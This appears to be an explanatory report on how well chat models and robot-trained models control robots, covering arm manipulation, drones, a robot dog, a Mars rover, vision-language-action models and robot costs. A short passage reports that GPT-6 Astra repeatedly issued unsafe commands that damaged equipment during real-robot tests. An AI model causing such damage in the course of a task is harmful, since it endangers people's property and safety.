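Turning an object while moving it is one of Astra's clearest weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues designed 36 scenes to test this, such as passing a long bar through a narrow opening or standing a book upright in a slot. Astra succeeded in 4 of the scenes without a demonstration and in half of the scenes with one. When it controlled a simulated humanoid that had fingers instead of grippers, it completed 19% of tasks, compared with 60.5% for the best trained policy.

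### Real arms

In 2024, researchers were already using general-purpose models to move real robots. In *PIVOT* (2024), software drew numbered arrows on the camera image to represent possible movements, and OpenAI's GPT-4V chose the best ones. The software then drew new arrows close to those, and the model chose again. Another project from that period had GPT-4 write out a path for the gripper, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the project relied on separate networks to find and outline the objects. Astra no longer needs such networks for simple tasks.

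A good interface can still help, especially with weaker models. *VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lets the model try out each movement on screen before the robot makes it. The model places a virtual gripper in a picture or three-dimensional view of the scene, checks how it looks, adjusts it, and then sends the real gripper there. In six simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 73% of attempts with this interface and Astra in 100%. Without it, most models did poorly, but Astra still succeeded in 93%.

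Hu and colleagues then used Astra and the virtual gripper to control a real mobile robot in a room. The robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts at five tasks: pulling a lamp's chain, putting a toy in a drawer, folding a towel, wiping a mark off a table and opening a basket. In one attempt, the robot could not remove the mark while holding the wipe, so Astra had the robot drop the wipe and push it across the table with a closed gripper. In the one failed attempt, the robot grabbed the lamp's stem instead of its chain, which was the same colour. A separate network estimated distances from the two cameras on the robot's wrist, so strictly this was a model with tools.

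Zhou and colleagues had less success with a real two-armed robot. They deliberately chose mostly awkward tasks. In one, for example, a mango was too long for the gripper to grasp lengthwise, and a peach blocked the way down. The table shows how many of five attempts succeeded.

| Task | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block on a plate | 5 | 5 |
| Grasp a mango beside a peach | 0 | 3 |
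| Fit a block into a close-fitting cup | 2 | 4 |
| Pour a cup's contents into a drawer | 2 | 5 |
| Swap fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 | 3 |
| All tasks | 10 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

Astra often chose a movement that was reasonable by itself but made the next one impossible. In one attempt, it grasped the block well but then turned the robot's wrist to its limit and could not place the block in the cup. In another, the robot knocked over the shelf. A person would foresee most of these problems. The virtual gripper might have prevented some of them because it shows the planned position in advance. But the differences in robots and tasks probably account for much of the gap between 40% and 96%.

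Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots because Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands. Some of these commands damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. The software rejected positions that the arm could not reach, but it did not guarantee that the arm would avoid obstacles on its way to a position.

Astra is also slow. In Zhou and colleagues' simulated LIBERO tasks, an attempt took 7.8 minutes on average, about nine times as long as with trained policies, and some attempts on the real robot took around 20 minutes. Hu and colleagues say most successful attempts cost a few dollars. They think their system suits assembly work where reliability matters more than speed, but not tasks such as catching a ball. They also suggest using it to record demonstrations for training faster policies, which would put a separate learned system back in control of the robot.

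## Chat models that program a robot instead of steering it

GPT-6 Astra can take minutes to do a simple job with a robot arm because it decides on every movement separately. A chat model can instead write a program that moves the robot. Writing it may take ten minutes, but afterwards the program can read a sensor and correct a motor many times a second without waiting for the model. But the model has to foresee what the robot will encounter. Many of these programs also call machine learning components made by other people.

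### What a program can and cannot do

Steering step by step is still slow. In *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, Gorpynich (2026) had Claude fly a small drone around a room until a particular picture was in the centre of the camera's view. At each step, Claude looked at a camera image and chose one move. A step took about 9 seconds, including 5.6 seconds for Claude's decision. A person walking at a normal pace covers more than 12 metres in 9 seconds, so a drone flown this way could not follow them.

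Williams reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) that Astra is also far too large to run on a robot, which would need something on board in case the internet connection failed. A short program would easily fit on the robot.

In Code as Policies, an early example of this method from 2023, a language model wrote Python programs for a robot to run. To put a cup on a plate, such a program might call one function to locate the cup and plate, calculate where the gripper should go, and pass that position to another function that moves the arm. Researchers call these ready-made functions primitives. In *CaP-X* (2026), a framework for testing models on this kind of work, perception primitives turn raw sensor data into labelled objects, and control primitives handle the geometry of moving the arm. The perception primitives usually rely on trained networks.

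A program can only work with what its primitives supply. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of this research, describes tests in which models did worse as researchers took away the primitives that handled more of the job. Programs written by people scored 88.5% on average, and no model matched that when it had to write its program in one go. But a program can do more varied things with simpler primitives, as *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) points out. OpenRUA, a recent system, supplies almost no primitives, so the model usually writes its own code for measuring distances, processing images and moving the robot.

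*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that these programs commonly don't check whether their perception primitives are right. If a primitive reports a cup in the wrong place, the gripper closes on air and the program carries on. Errors also multiply over a long job, as they do for driving models on long routes.

### Project Fetch

Anthropic tested this approach on a robot dog, first with people in charge and then almost without them. In August 2025, Ilie and colleagues asked eight Anthropic employees, none of them a robotics expert, to program the dog to fetch a beach ball. They randomly split the employees into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. Each team first steered the dog with the manufacturer's handheld controller. The team then had to connect a computer to the dog's camera and lidar, write its own steering program, and finally make the dog find and fetch the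 ball by itself.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six, but neither got the dog to fetch the ball by itself. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot, because some online advice was wrong. The other team believed it, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Claude Opus 4.1, the best Claude model at the time, could not do the tasks alone and also got stuck connecting to the robot.

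By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 could do most of them alone. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and its move to each new task.

| | Time for the four tasks both teams had completed | Total lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 min | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude, 2025 | 181 min | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | 9 min 35 s | 1,045 |

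The gap is so large that the small number of people and trials hardly matters. But it mostly measures how quickly people can get unfamiliar equipment working. Specialists who knew the robot would probably have been much faster than either team.

Opus 4.7 still could not make the dog fetch. Its program walked the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but could not control it well enough to get it there. People using the handheld controller had managed this after some practice, by seeing how each push sent the ball off course and adjusting the next one. A program must contain all those corrections before the dog sets off. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, so the dog was capable of fetching. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could probably write one too, with more time and better supporting software.

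The dog's gait was one of two important parts that were ready-made. A program only had to request a speed and a direction, and the manufacturer's software moved the legs. In 2025 the team with Claude requested one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the dog. Ilie and colleagues acknowledge that none of the tasks involved the harder, low-level side of robot control.

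The other was the object detector, which finds the ball in the camera picture. Opus 4.7 chose an outdated detection algorithm and had to work around its faults, which probably explains why one of its three attempts at this task took much longer than the others. Modern detectors are nearly always trained networks, so Opus 4.7 was almost certainly relying on a second learned system. The 2025 team had trained its own detector to recognise green balls, but it stopped working when the ball was on green artificial grass.

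### Drone-Bench

Andon Labs, which also ran the butter test, designed Drone-Bench in consultation with Anthropic. A model must write software that lets a drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* divides the job into five subtasks: building a 3D map of the office from video, locating the drone on it, flying between rooms, recognising the person from a photo, and following them. Andon tests the code for each subtask in simulation and compares it with programs that its staff wrote with the help of coding agents. A model that reaches this baseline has done as well as a capable team with modern tools, but the staff are AI experts, not full-time roboticists, and specialists might do better.

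People chose the five-part plan. One reader questioned it in the discussion of *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, where Andon's researchers presented the benchmark. The reader argued that someone looking for a person in a room would walk in and avoid obstacles as they appeared, rather than map the whole place first. The researchers replied that the alternative was to let the model choose every movement, and they had found that models were very bad at this and far too slow to follow anyone.

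As of mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 was the best of the 15 models tested. The best of its ten simulated runs reached the baseline on four of the five subtasks, and its average run did so on three. On the fifth subtask, the 3D map, the best result was about 47% of the baseline.

The map also caused the failure on a real drone. Fable's program detected and followed a person better than the baseline program did, but it couldn't fly the drone from one room to another. Errors in the map caused errors in the drone's estimated position and then in its route, and the drone flew into a wall where the program had placed a doorway. The program apparently didn't compare the map with the view ahead, which is the weakness that *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* describes.

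Average results trail the best results by about six months. Fable's average in mid-2026 was roughly level with the best single runs of earlier models at the start of the year. A best-of-ten score can make a model look more reliable than it is, since a model that succeeds in 20% of runs has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Once a drone is in the air, the average matters more. But an engineer can have a model write ten programs, try them all in a simulator and keep the best, which is impossible when the model chooses each movement as it goes. This works only if the simulator is realistic enough to show which program will work best in reality.

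Fable did some checking of this kind without a person's help. In one run, it built a crude simulation and used it to find simple bugs before submitting its code. In another, it calculated the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees by tracing the grout lines between floor tiles to their vanishing point. Chat models often misjudge such angles by eye, so it makes sense for them to calculate them instead.

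In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to beat the baseline on all five Drone-Bench subtasks, as Bloj (2026) reports in *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus*, so building the map is no longer a barrier in simulation. On a real flight, all five parts have to work one after another, and the benchmark covers only slow flying in one office with few people. It also allows ready-made algorithms, and Anthropic notes that known methods exist for every subtask and that the difficulty is finding, adapting and combining them. Recognising a face normally takes a trained network, so Drone-Bench tests a model with tools.

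### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed routes on Mars that Claude had planned. Nobody can steer a rover there live, because a signal from Earth takes about twenty minutes to arrive. Human planners normally study images of the ground and set waypoints (fixed points along the route), usually no more than 100 metres apart. Claude did this work for the two drives, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

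Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a route, then criticised and revised it. It then wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format NASA developed for its rovers. Claude needed a lot of preparation for this. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) first gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover.

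The engineers ran the finished commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. NASA JPL says the AI created the route without input from human route planners, but Anthropic mentions minor changes afterwards. Ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen gave the engineers a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor, so the rover's drivers split the route more precisely there.

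Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. Its navigation software, AutoNav, steered it around obstacles between waypoints. AutoNav has only the rover's view of the ground and can't plan far ahead, so it needs waypoints from a planner with a wider view. NASA's animation of the second drive shows the rover evaluating several possible paths across a height map made from its data. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that human planners use such animations to see why the rover chose one path over another.

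Conventional geometry is enough to compare paths on a height map, so these drives may have needed no learned system besides Claude. They are still weak evidence that a language model could drive a car. The second drive took two and a half hours at about 100 metres an hour, nothing else was moving on the ground it crossed, and engineers could check the whole plan before the rover set off. Claude did roughly what a sat nav does on Earth, but the task was harder because there were no roads to follow. The engineers expect Claude to halve the time they spend planning routes.

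### Does a self-made controller count?

Strictly speaking, a chat model that trains its own controller relies on a second learned system, unlike one that writes ordinary code. How much this difference should matter depends on what the controller adds.

Holder (2026), in *DroneBench*, a separate project from Andon's, asked models to write controllers made only of formulas for a simulated drone. The usual solution is called PID control:

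correction = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of the error

P, I and D are fixed numbers that the programmer has to tune. To fly the drone to a point, one PID loop calculates how far it should tilt, and another adjusts the rotors until it reaches that tilt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working controllers, though not in every attempt, and one of them was slow to respond. Where code like this is enough, a language model needs no other learned system.

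Models can also save what they learn from practice as code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which models practised each of ten tasks five times with a simulated humanoid. They kept only the notes and code they had written, then tried the tasks in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano or adding numbers on an abacus. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry to the washing machine. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, probably because a ready-made controller handled the walking.

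Formulas work less well for perception. A programmer can write a rule that finds a green ball by looking for a patch of green pixels, but it will fail on green grass, as the trained detector did at first in Project Fetch. No one has a formula that reliably recognises a pedestrian in any light. A chat model can recognise both the ball and the pedestrian, but it takes seconds, so a program that has to track them needs a faster detector, which in practice means a trained network.

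A robot that depends on such a detector is using another machine learning system. Without the detector, the robot could see only once every few seconds and could not play fetch. A downloaded detector also depends on people having collected and labelled thousands of pictures for the purpose. One can argue that it hardly counts as help, because the chat model could have found the ball by itself in a still picture, so the detector adds speed more than knowledge. A faster chat model might make it unnecessary.

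A trained walking policy is a clearer case because it adds a skill that the chat model lacks, as well as speed. The models that Berman and colleagues tested could not make a humanoid stand up, even with the simulator paused between commands.

A chat model could now plausibly train that network itself, although models in Embody usually did better by writing code than by training a policy. Holder gave Opus 4.6 a small vision-language model that could not turn a picture of an arrow into a direction of travel. Opus tested it, chose a fine-tuning method, fixed a fault in how the data was tokenised, and trained it until it steered without errors. This was a single attempt with very clear arrows, and Holder had supplied a function that could produce any number of labelled pictures. Results on real robots are stronger. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes ENPIRE, a system in which coding agents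 repeatedly reset a scene, run a policy, check the outcome and improve the policy. Policies trained this way succeeded 99% of the time at fiddly jobs such as organising a box of pins.

One argument for counting this as the language model's success is that no robotics engineer designed the policy. A company that wants a robot to sort pins may not care how many networks are inside it if one request to a chat model produces them all. Another argument is that what counts as one "system" depends partly on packaging. NVIDIA's Alpamayo contains a separate action expert, yet most people would call it one model. Similarly, the robot would work the same way if the chat model's maker shipped the model in one file with a walking network it had trained.

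The packaging argument also works against them, because Alpamayo was trained on driving data and nobody offers it as proof that general training is enough. A self-trained walking network gets its skill from a very large number of simulated steps and falls. The chat model could set up that practice without having the skill itself. People still build much of what the training requires, including the simulator, the robot and often the test for success. The new network can also fail in its own ways, so someone has to test it separately, however good the chat model is.

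So the self-trained policy still counts as a second system, though it could matter a lot to the economy even if no chat model ever learns to move a robot's leg directly.

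## Robots run by models trained on robot data

The robots that fold towels and sort parcels in 2026 mostly run on models trained on recordings of robots at work. Developers usually start with a vision-language model and turn it into a vision-language-action (VLA) model, as Google DeepMind did with RT-2. Three leading model families are Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, the π models from the US start-up Physical Intelligence, and Helix, from the humanoid robot company Figure. Each includes a language model that has been trained on far more robot data than a chat model has.

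### From a picture to a burst of movement

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, consists of two networks. The larger one is Gemma 3, an open language model from Google with 4 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. It serves as the backbone, which interprets the pictures and the instruction. The other network, with 860 million parameters, is an action expert that generates the movements, much like the one in NVIDIA's driving models.

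Suppose someone tells the robot to put a cup in the sink. The backbone processes the camera images and the instruction as it would a question about the scene. The action expert combines the backbone's internal results with the robot's current joint angles and outputs a short sequence of future joint positions, called an action chunk. Ordinary motor controllers then move the arm through those positions.

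In π0, the company's first model (2024), a chunk held 50 positions, or one second of movement on the faster robots. The robot carried out the first half second and took new pictures, which the model used to generate another chunk. The model therefore received new pictures about twice a second, while the joints received 50 commands a second.

A language model could not write text fast enough to keep up with this. Two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, need 14 numbers per position, or 700 per one-second chunk. At one token per number and 100 tokens a second, writing one second of movement would take seven seconds. RT-2 wrote its movements as tokens, and its largest version produced only one to three commands a second. π0's action expert used flow matching, as Alpamayo does, to produce all 700 numbers together in ten steps.

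The robot doesn't respond to new pictures until it starts the next chunk. A cup sliding at 10 centimetres a second moves 5 centimetres in half a second, which is enough for the gripper to miss it. The arm can also jerk where two chunks meet, for example if one goes left round a bottle and the next goes right. In June 2025 Physical Intelligence published a remedy called real-time action chunking, which starts computing the next chunk while the arm is still moving. It leaves unchanged the movements the arm will make during the computation, and generates the rest to follow smoothly from them.

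### Slow planners and fast controllers

*Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind split its first Gemini Robotics model between two computers. The backbone ran in a data centre and responded in under 160 milliseconds, and a smaller network on the robot turned the response into movements. The system took about a quarter of a second to turn a picture into a new chunk of commands, but each chunk held several commands, so the robot still received 50 a second.

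Figure separated the two parts further. In the first version of its Helix system, from February 2025, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters interpreted the scene seven to nine times a second. It passed the result, as a list of numbers, to a network with 80 million parameters, which set the positions of the humanoid's upper body and fingers 200 times a second. The small network also received camera images directly, so it could respond to a slipping parcel before the large model's next update.

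Helix 02, from January 2026, added a third network that keeps the whole body balanced and issues 1,000 commands a second. Figure trained this network on recordings of human movement and in simulation, and said it replaced more than 100,000 lines of hand-written code. A robot run by a language model alone would have to rely on code of that kind, which Figure, at least, has been replacing with learned components.

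For jobs that last minutes, developers add another model to do the planning. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of three models (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). One is a VLA that can control an entire humanoid. Another, Gemini Robotics ER 2, breaks a request into steps, passes each step to the first VLA, checks whether it worked and tries again if it failed. The third is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot, for places without reliable internet. Google built it on its Gemma models (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, 2026).

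The planner is close to an ordinary chat model. It is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash and outputs only text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* explains that it can search the web or call other software, but leaves the movements to whichever VLA the robot uses. In one of Parada's examples, someone asks a humanoid to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf. It walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps and puts the can in the bin. Parada says the robots still need to move faster.

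A planner that moves a robot through a vision-language-action model (VLA) is using a tool, so it is not evidence that a general-purpose model can move a robot unaided. But chat models can already do part of the planner's job. Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help the robots track their progress, and Elon Musk has described Grok as the future coordinator of Tesla's Optimus robots.

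### Where the robot data comes from

Most of the data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while software records the camera images and the robot's movements. The roboticist who devised the Robot Olympics, a set of household challenges for robots, says this typically means doing a task hundreds of times. He told Scientific American that he had expected some of the challenges, such as turning a key in a lock, to require force sensors, but that Physical Intelligence completed them with cameras alone by adding more demonstrations (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*).

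The amount of data needed for each task varies widely. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of recordings for most of the Olympic tasks. The company had already trained the model on a much larger dataset. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe in an easy setting, where it succeeded 70% of the time. In a messier setting, it used 3,000 demonstrations and the robot succeeded 40% of the time.

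Carmakers can collect training data more easily than robot companies because their customers drive every day anyway. A robot arm produces such data only while someone is steering it, which makes teleoperation expensive, so robot companies have looked for other sources.

- **Simulation.** SkildAI, a US start-up, trains its models on huge numbers of simulated movements with many different robot bodies. Simulated walking carries over to real robots better than simulated handling of objects, which depends on friction and contact forces that are hard to reproduce.
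- **Human video.** Videos of people doing chores are plentiful, but they contain no joint angles or forces, and a hand is not a gripper. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its models began to benefit from such videos as the company scaled up their training.
- **Practice.** A robot can also improve by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Physical Intelligence did this with π*0.6 in November 2025 to raise both its success rate and its speed.

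None of these sources removes the need for specialised training. They change who, or what, supplies the practice.

### What language training adds

RT-2's success with the German flag suggested that a robot can draw on knowledge from the web, and a 2025 experiment by Physical Intelligence supports this. The company trained versions of π0.5 with and without pictures and text from the web. Leaving out the web data hurt performance most when the instruction named a kind of object missing from the robot recordings.

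Robot training can also damage that knowledge. Physical Intelligence found that a new action expert, which starts from random values, sends disruptive corrections back into the backbone during training, making the robot worse at following instructions. The company now blocks those corrections. It trains the backbone separately on robot data, by having it predict movements as tokens, and continues to train it on ordinary pictures and text.

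*π0.7* (2026) reports that Physical Intelligence's newest model can combine skills from different tasks to follow instructions that were not in its training data. The company trained it with much more detailed prompts than earlier models received, so that it could learn from recordings of varied quality and style. The company credits the improvement more to the training method than to the network's design.

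Other companies have not started from a language model. 1X, which makes a household humanoid, derives movements from a network trained to generate video, and Generalist AI relies on a large collection of real robot recordings. Rivière and Denain think all these companies are making a similar bet, that broad training followed by a little specialised training works better than training on one task from scratch.

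The Toyota Research Institute trained one model on many tasks, fine-tuned it on each test task and compared it with models trained on that task alone. The tests included about 1,800 attempts with real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The broadly trained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly every task.

The large number of attempts matters because robot test results vary by chance. If a robot succeeds in 40 of 50 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Many small studies therefore can't show whether a method did well because it is good or by chance.

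But the Toyota model got its broad training from roughly 1,700 hours of robot recordings and used a pretrained network only to encode pictures and instructions, so it was not a converted chat model. The study is good evidence that training on many robot tasks helps a model learn a new one. It provides little evidence about whether training on web data helps, and none that a language model could do without robot data.

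### Which jobs robots can do

Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks in February 2026, choosing the best available robot for each. They excluded robots that only repeat scripted movements, as most industrial robots still do.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In production | Picking items of varying weight and fragility; inspecting things underwater |
| In pilots | Delivering food; transporting a person inside a building |
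| Works in the lab | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Works in the lab with serious limits | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Three of the four tasks in the top two rows involve moving from place to place, which a robot can do despite small errors. It can still cross a room if it is 10 centimetres off course, but it can't pick up a glass if its hand is off by that much.

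Success rates for handling objects range from over 99% to about half.

| Job | Robot or developer | Success rate | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking | Amazon's Vulcan and similar robots | Over 99% | Close to equal |
| Package sorting | Figure | About 95% | One quarter |
| Folding napkins | DYNA Robotics | 99.4% | About 60% |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence | 95% | About one fifth for simple items |
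| Folding jeans and similar items | Physical Intelligence | 75% | One tenth or less |
| Threading shoelaces | ByteDance | 83% | One fifth |
| Robot Olympics tasks | Physical Intelligence | 52% on average | One fifth for turning a key |

Most of these figures come from the companies themselves. The warehouse picking figure comes from interviews with roboticists, some of whom thought it might be as high as 99.9%. A robot that picks 300 items an hour would need help three times an hour at 99%, but only about once every three hours at 99.9%.

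Vulcan does well partly because Amazon arranged the work around it. The arm stands in an area without people, moves goods between storage compartments and calls a human worker when it can't handle an item. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy boxes from containers, needs an employee to bring it to the right place first.

Figure's hour of uncut video is better evidence than the usual short clips. It shows a humanoid handling cardboard boxes roughly and plastic packages more gently, and turning each one so that a scanner could read the barcode. DYNA has the best evidence of sustained work. Its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. But towels are flat and nearly identical, unlike a family's laundry.

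Robots also appear to be much better at precise insertion in a narrow setting. In one project a robot plugged in four kinds of rigid connector without failure, although each took 27 seconds. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids connect flexible cables to battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. No robot had attempted Rivière and Denain's task of connecting several cables inside a cramped PC case and then starting the computer.

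A slow robot can still be useful because it can work longer hours than a person. One that works at a third of a person's speed for 20 hours a day does nearly seven hours of human work. At home, it can fold laundry while its owner is out.

### New objects and new homes

Rivière and Denain think the main gap between demonstrations and useful robots is transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Warehouse robots can often work without it because managers can keep their surroundings the same. Home robots need it because people buy a different duvet or leave the dishwasher half full, and collecting another nine hours of recordings after each change would be impractical.

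A demonstration can make a robot's skill look more general than it is. Physical Intelligence's robot used keys to open a lockbox and a door, but it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learned those particular locks. A robot with that limitation may succeed in every filmed attempt and still fail on the locks in another house.

Some skills do transfer to new homes and objects. The company trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes, and in new homes it tidied bedrooms almost as well as a model trained in those homes, though often not on the first try. π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Most of the other household tasks had not been tested for transfer. The tidying and laundry tests mostly involved new rooms and objects, which may be easier for a robot to deal with than familiar objects in an unusual state, such as a pan with burnt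 food stuck to it.

Results since February have narrowed the gap somewhat. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 used kitchen appliances it had not encountered in training and folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no laundry recordings. On difficult jobs such as making espresso, it matched earlier models that the company had trained for each job alone. Parada reports that Google's on-device model can learn to control a new two-armed robot from a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. Both companies are describing their own products, and Google's model still needs robot data for each new kind of robot.

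Robots have also started doing more varied paid work. One business uses Physical Intelligence's models to pack online orders, a job conventional automation had never managed because the goods, bags and machines vary too much. The business told Physical Intelligence that each new generation from π0 to π0.6 was markedly faster and more reliable. A customer's recommendation of its supplier is weaker evidence than a count of failures would be.

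Robots fail about 88% of the time on household tasks, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). This is compatible with a 95% success rate for T-shirts, because the average depends on how many hard chores are included. The 88% figure is a better guide than the T-shirt figure to what a buyer could expect from one robot asked to do every chore.

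Rivière and Denain expected chat models to contribute mainly by planning, such as deciding where objects belong. Seven months later, GPT-6 Astra overtook the policies trained on robot data on RoboDojo by controlling the simulated arms itself. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) calls the success of such off-the-shelf models perhaps the most surprising recent development in robotics. Astra's lead came from tasks with varied scenes and open-ended instructions, so general-purpose models may help most with adapting to new scenes and instructions, even if a trained policy still has to make the fine movements.

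### What robots could do and what they cost

A robot that can do a job may still be too expensive to use. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (September 2026) estimates both ability and cost for the whole US economy. It presents an index of how exposed each job is to current robots, defined as any autonomous machines that sense and act, including self-driving cars.

The index covers about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks. *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (中村, 2026) explains that Claude rated the tasks. Claude judged whether robots could do each task and in which of three settings: a place built for robots, such as an assembly line; an orderly place shared with people, such as a warehouse; or an unpredictable place, such as a street. The ratings also accounted for how much time workers spend on each task. Where there was no example of a robot doing a task, Claude sometimes judged by similar tasks.

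*로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026) reports that physical tasks take up 46% of US working time and that robots could do 74% of that in at least one setting. Multiplying the two gives 34% of all working time. But most of this work is possible for robots only in limited settings. Robots can do much of the work in driving and warehouse jobs, but little of the work of nurses or general repairers, even in tightly controlled surroundings.

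The researchers compared the yearly cost of a robot, including purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision, with the pay of people doing the same amount of work. Robots were cheaper for only 0.3% of job tasks, weighted by working time, which is less than a hundredth of the work they could technically do.

Welding shows why the share is so small. Robots with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves heavy parts into place, climbs ladders and inspects the result. Automating the whole job would cost about five times as much as paying a person to do it. Packing is one of the few jobs where robots already compete on price, and they can do 97% of the job.

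Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year. If that continues, they will be about 11% lower by the end of 2030, and even a 20% fall would raise the cost-competitive share only to 0.8%. Anthropic calculates that the share would take 40 years to reach 10% at this rate, by which time prices would be about 70% lower. Robots have also improved slowly, becoming able each year to do about 2% of the physical work that was previously beyond them. At that rate, the share of physical work they can't do would fall from 26% to about 24% by 2030.

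Anthropic also modelled faster progress, and past trends may be a poor guide if mass production of humanoids grows quickly. A better language model could lower some costs, such as installation and supervision. It would not make the arm or its motors cheaper, so a robot run by a chat model would also have the cost problem.

Having Claude do the rating made it practical to cover 19,000 tasks, but the percentages are based on one model's judgments of the tasks, the time they take, the robots' abilities and the costs, not on measurements. If Claude gives too much weight to companies' demonstrations, for instance, that error will affect the whole index, and rating more tasks won't average it out. Jobs with higher exposure have had larger falls in wages and employment over the past 50 years, which is some evidence that the index reflects something real, but foreign competition and older kinds of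 automation may also have hurt those jobs.

The ratings based on similar tasks are the most doubtful. They depend on the idea that a robot that can do one job can also do a similar one, and Rivière and Denain warn against assuming this unless someone has shown it. So the 74% is more likely to be too high than too low. This problem affects the 0.3% less, because high costs would rule out most of the doubtful tasks anyway.

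## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. The control rate given is for the whole system, and it can be far higher than the rate of the language model inside it.

| Case | Arrangement | Learned separately | Control rate | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in the Toyota | Unaided | Nothing that drove | Under 0.1 Hz | Closed course at walking pace |
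| Talk2Drive | Model with tools | Perception in the self-driving system | One command per spoken request | Test tracks, with a human ready to take over |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Trained for the task | Driving, with an action expert | About 10 Hz | Public roads, with a human ready to take over |
| XPeng's second-generation VLA | Trained for the task | Driving | Not published | Public roads, with a human ready to take over |
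| Waymo | Trained for the task, as an adviser only | Sensor fusion, prediction and path planning | Not published | Public roads with nobody at the wheel |
| Claude balancing a simulated robot dog | Unaided | Nothing | 0.2 to 0.4 Hz, with the simulator paused | Balanced, but could not stand up |
| GPT-6 Astra moving real robot arms | Unaided, or with one tool | Nothing, or distance estimation | One movement at a time | Simple household tasks |
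| Claude programming a robot dog | Model with tools | Object detector, possibly the gait | Set by the program | Reached a ball, but could not bring it back |
| Claude planning Perseverance's route | Possibly unaided | Possibly nothing | One plan per drive | 456 metres of empty ground |
| π0 and its successors | Trained for the task | Robot movement, with an action expert | 50 Hz in π0 | Folding laundry, tidying bedrooms |
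| Figure's Helix | Trained for the task | Robot movement and balance | 200 Hz, and 1,000 Hz for balance | Sorting packages |

Every unaided success in the table came on a task that allowed for delays. Nothing moved on the rover's route, a robot arm can pause in mid-air, and the Toyota could stop between cones. Every system that drives in traffic contains networks trained on driving data. Nobody appears to have published a test of an unaided model in traffic, so the pattern alone can't prove that one would fail there. The reasons for the pattern are better evidence, and they concern speed, spatial sense, low-level control and reliability.

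### Speed

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres each second. The distance it needs to stop is

distance = speed × latency + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 7 metres per second every second, so the braking itself needs about 14 metres. The rest of the stopping distance depends on latency.

| Driver | Latency | Distance before braking | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
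| Network running at 10 Hz | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 15 m |
| Typical person | about 1.5 s | 21 m | 35 m |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.9 s | 68 m | 82 m |
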